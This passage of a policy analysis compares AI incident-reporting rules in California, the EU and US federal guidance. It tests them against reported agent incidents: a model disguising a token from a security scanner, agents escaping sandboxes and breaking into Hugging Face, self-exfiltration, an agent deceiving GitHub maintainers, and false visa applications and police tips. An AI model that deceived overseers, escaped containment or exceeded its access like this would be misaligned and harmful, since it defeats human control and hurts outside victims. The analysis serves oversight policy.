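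A much less publicised episode fits the deception clause better. An OpenAI model disguised a login token so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and stated this purpose in its reasoning. This was clearly deception aimed at the developer's controls. Whether OpenAI had to report it would still depend on the catastrophic-risk condition, and a disguised token is hardly evidence of such a risk. The condition therefore excludes most of the events that the rest of the clause describes.

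As Arnold and Llerena point out, the clause also puts events in the wrong order. The duty to report begins only once the developer knows whether a model was deceptive and what the episode implies about catastrophic risk. A developer may have to investigate for weeks to learn this, and governments want reports partly to find out such things.

Snow's conclusion is a reasonable reading of a narrow law. It may not be final, because California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the intrusion. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

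### The disputed exemption for evaluations

Some accounts give a different reason why OpenAI had no duty to report. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local likewise described the reporting requirements as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

The exemption in SB 53 is narrower than this, since it applies only to the deception clause. If an agent had caused a death by shutting down a hospital's systems during an evaluation, the clause on loss of control would still have applied. Even within the deception clause, the exemption covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. ExploitGym was a test of hacking, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that OpenAI had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.

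A developer could argue for a broader reading of the exemption for evaluations. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers and told its models to hack, so it could claim that the test was meant to get them to bypass security controls. This is hard to accept because the agents' instructions limited each of them to one specified vulnerability. The exemption also does not cover the first escape attempt and the first notes on the message board, because both came from training runs in the spring.

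The exemption is sensible. If a tester asks a model to fool a monitor and the model does so, the state would learn from a report only that the test had worked. The exemption covers only tests designed to elicit the behaviour, which keeps it narrow as long as developers record the purpose of each test in advance. Otherwise, a company could claim after an incident that its test was designed to elicit deception.

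AISI's case falls outside the clause for a different reason. The law counts only deception of the frontier developer, and the agent with the false identities deceived maintainers on GitHub. Under this definition, a developer may have to report a model to the state for misleading the developer but not for misleading the public.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face intrusion, though it may have done so only as a precaution. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI was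 required to report the intrusion, because it arguably caused none of the listed harms. The European Commission has stated in guidance that cybersecurity breaches can be serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show how they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has done so. The version published in July 2025 lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the events to report and expressly includes the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights. The brackets bring in both a thief who takes the weights and a model that copies itself, as the proposed class does. The deadlines for a first report run from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved:

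- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltrated weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The theft of a model must therefore be reported sooner than a death, presumably because the authorities may still be able to limit what the thief does with the model. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so a five-day limit would have expired on 25 July.

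The debate in Europe is now about how much OpenAI reported rather than whether it should have reported. Fischer and Presta, citing Euronews, write that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, notes that the European rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons among developers.

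### What Washington did in October 2026

US federal law imposes no general duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the older rules that might apply. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A developer may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in a test if there is no data breach and no effect on investors or consumers.

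In late September, several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on controls and audits that President Trump called "morally binding". The visa applications that Anthropic disclosed on 8 October led to the first action of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which told companies to report and immediately remedy any "rogue behavior" (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). That category is far broader than SB 53's definition, but no statute makes the directive enforceable.

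The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It then had until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force put Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary, in charge of building a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). It did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

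A day later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published the voluntary practices that define a control incident by an agent's significant uninstructed actions. A footnote distinguishes control incidents, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its information is the target. The Hugging Face intrusion was both a control incident for OpenAI, the operator, and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, the victim. The visa applications were probably only a control incident. The agencies' other examples of control incidents include unauthorised communications with outsiders and unauthorised financial transactions, which need not involve hacking.

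*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the practices also create channels for sharing information about near misses with the three agencies. The practices leave severity scores for future work, so two laboratories could still disagree about which actions are significant enough to count. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants and listed incident information sharing among the areas that need more work.

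| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious physical injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois), from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| US securities rules | Cybersecurity incident that matters to a public company's investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters |
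| US federal practices (voluntary) | Control incident or near miss | No legal deadline |

### Three triggers and one chronology

How much the choice of trigger matters is easiest to see by applying different ones to the same events. Suppose that a law required OpenAI to report within either 72 hours or 15 days of discovery, the limits used in the state laws, and that its trigger was one of the following:

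- Injury: a person dies or suffers bodily injury.
- Lost barrier: an agent defeats a working technical barrier.
- Potential exposure: an agent may have reached an outside system without permission, and the developer cannot rule it out.

| Trigger | First event that meets it | When OpenAI had the evidence | Due under a 72-hour limit | Due under a 15-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | None | Never | Never | Never |
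| Lost barrier | 26 May | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Potential exposure | 26 May | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. A rule based on injury would never have required a report. A rule based on a lost barrier would have required one before the attack under the 72-hour limit, but only on the attack's second day under the 15-day limit. A rule based on potential exposure would have required one at least a month before the attack under either limit.

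The same event on 26 May meets two of the triggers, but they need different evidence. An OpenAI team saw some disallowed internet access around then. This showed that an agent might have reached outside systems, but not whether it had got past a barrier or used an open path. On 27 June, on-call staff saw agents using the package service to get into the network, which pointed to a defeated barrier. A cautious lawyer might argue that OpenAI had proof only on 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken over the service. The 15-day limit would then have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. NIH's rule on potential exposures at BSL-3 avoids this kind of delay.

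A rule on near misses, like the British one for failed filters, could have applied as early as 8 May, when an agent tried and failed to get files through the package service. But OpenAI could have reported the attempt only if someone there had noticed it, and the published accounts do not show that anyone did at the time.

An earlier report might not have prevented anything. OpenAI's staff saw the activity in June and advised that the run could continue, and a state office with a one-paragraph notice might have done no better. But a legal duty to report would at least have required someone to decide whether the event qualified, which would probably have brought the alert to people with the authority to stop the run.

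The two stricter triggers give different answers in other cases. A rule based on lost barriers would never have applied to AISI's agents, because they used a connection the institute had given them, but potential exposure was evident once staff saw data leaving the test system on 28 July. The same goes for Anthropic's agents, which took an open path. On 9 July, by contrast, an OpenAI agent had defeated only the inner layer of its sandbox, so a barrier had failed but the agent had not reached anyone outside.

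### What each rule catches before anyone is hurt

The table below applies the rules to the four proposed classes, assuming that the failure has caused no injury and no serious damage.

| Class | State laws (California, New York, Illinois) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | US federal practices (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox circumvention | Only through the deception clause | Not by itself | Yes, if significant and uninstructed |
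| External resource use | Almost never, since deceiving outsiders does not count | Perhaps, if it amounts to a serious cyberattack | Yes, if significant and uninstructed |
| Weight exfiltration | Only if a model deceived its developer to do it | Yes, under the Code | Only if an agent did it without instructions |
| Self-propagation | Only through the deception clause | Not named; perhaps as a cyberattack | Yes, if significant and uninstructed |

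The state laws explicitly cover model weights, but they never require a report when a person steals weights without causing harm. The European code requires one within five days. The federal practices cover the widest range of agent behaviour but exclude thefts by people, which ordinary cybersecurity rules are supposed to cover. No binding rule in the table clearly requires a report when an agent defeats its sandbox and then stops.

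None of the four clauses in the state laws depends on whether an outsider needs to be told, and SB 53 contains no duty to notify a victim. Fischer and Presta describe what can happen when companies decide for themselves when and how to disclose a failure. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the message to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

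### Proposals for a wider trigger

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. For other events, they want the requirement to depend on how much the event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. An event would qualify if it was unexpected, revealed advanced ability in biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. An agency would refine the list over time, dropping kinds of event that everyone had come to understand. They also want regulators to be able to demand details afterwards, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long detection took and whether there had been earlier warnings.

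GovAI makes seven recommendations. Reporting should cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious cases. Developers should have to preserve specified data, make agents easier to trace to their operators, and plan repairs that somebody checks. Governments should test safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly. Better tracing would have helped the volunteers who found message boards on public websites in September but could rarely tell whose agents had written on them.

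*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, is more cautious about rewriting the law. It warns that regulating early may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people unprotected. It treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules and says California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. That aim is hard to reconcile with Cal OES's reading of the threshold, under which the best-documented incident of the year did not require a report.

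OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company had supported the law only after the governor signed it. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because the wording covers conduct that could do this, whether or not it does, the requirement might have applied as early as 26 May, when agents used other people's credentials at Hugging Face.

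But OpenAI's definition would not cover the model that escaped its sandbox to post a contest entry on GitHub, since that model bypassed only OpenAI's own controls. It also would not cover Anthropic's visa applications or false police tip, because both forms were open to everyone. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and at the end of November Fischer and Presta still described SB 53's definition as narrow.

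A law could also require developers to report any event that weakens a safety claim they have published. SB 53 already makes large developers publish a framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights and manage the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If a company stated that its test agents had no route to the internet, it would have to report any agent that got online, whether the agent had broken a barrier or found a path open. This rule would avoid arguments about deception and catastrophic risk, and regulators could check the company's claim against the logs.

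The rule's weakness is that developers can avoid reporting failures by making fewer or vaguer claims. For example, a developer could replace "no internet access" with "appropriate network controls". The rule would therefore work only if the law also specified which claims developers must make and how precise those claims must be.

### Too many reports

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require a report of every security incident at an AI company. If every run in which an agent might have got online counted as a potential exposure, Anthropic's July review alone could have produced up to 141,006 reports. Training would produce many more, since Claude Mythos Preview got round network restrictions in about 0.01 per cent of training episodes, or 100 in every million.

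Developers would file far fewer reports if they had to report only when there is some sign that an agent got out, and if they could report similar events together. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most incidents and fast notice only for the most severe. A developer still containing an incident could send a brief notice at once and the details later. California already requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. That summary could include a table of attempted and successful escapes. The 100 reports would then become one line in a quarterly summary, and developers would report separately any escape that reached an outsider.

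Requiring reports on a wide range of failures is also easier to justify when each report takes little work. A report under SB 53 needs a date and a few sentences, but the law requires one only for deaths and catastrophes, which the authorities would hear about anyway.

### Less testing and less searching

Companies might test less if they had to report the incidents that testing produced. Arnold and Llerena accept that this can happen when a duty covers only what a risk assessment finds and nobody sets a minimum standard for the assessment, because the company that looks least carefully then has the least to disclose. They would set minimum requirements and let companies combine and anonymise their reports so that they are not punished for finding problems. Exempting escapes that a tester asked for, as the deception clause tries to do, removes another reason to avoid hard tests.

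Deadlines that run from discovery have a similar flaw. Hoefer uses the false police tip to show how several clocks can run at once. The model sent it in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. A 15-day limit like California's would not have started until September, so a company with poor monitoring could report an incident months after it happened without breaking the rule. GovAI's proposal on preserving data and OpenAI's on monitoring models in training could both help, because a developer that has to monitor its models and keep the logs has less opportunity to remain ignorant of incidents.

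### Confidentiality

A useful report explains what failed, who knew and when. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would most want the same information. A company's lawyers may therefore cut a report down to the legal minimum, and SB 53 requires very little.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 Cal OES will publish only anonymised totals. This keeps a report away from the press but does not stop the attorney general from acting on it. A safe harbour would also restrict enforcement. It could follow NIH's draft biosafety policy, under which NIH would not use voluntary reports for enforcement unless a pathogen got out or infected somebody. The equivalent for AI would protect a laboratory that reported a failed sandbox, but not one whose agent had broken into a company. The federal task force discussed something similar for victims at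 its November meeting, when it considered how critical infrastructure providers could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

Too much secrecy is also harmful. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from passing on what they learn about models in internal use, since the federal government may be better able to act on it. They also say that much of the early understanding of the Hugging Face intrusion came from outside experts working from public facts. Sending the full report to a few agencies and publishing a shorter account once the flaw is fixed could meet both needs.

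### Agents built on open models

All of these state laws place the reporting duty on companies that train very large models. But anyone can build an agent on an open-weight model without becoming a frontier developer, and the worm in the University of Toronto experiments ran on a model small enough for a single graphics processor. Matias and Zhang argue that thresholds based on computing power cannot account for agents at all. They propose assessing risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works, and spreading reporting duties along the chain from the model's developer to the business that deploys it.

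This would bring in many small companies that have no security staff, which would make excessive reporting worse. Matias and Zhang propose shared infrastructure to reduce the burden of reporting, and common standards for what a report should contain. Even so, a criminal who releases an agent will not report it, and neither will a hobbyist who does not know that an agent has escaped. In these cases the first report has to come from the victim or from whoever hosts the machines. Victims do not need to know who trained the model to file a report, but they do need a form for recording what the agent accessed or changed, and an authority that is obliged to read it.
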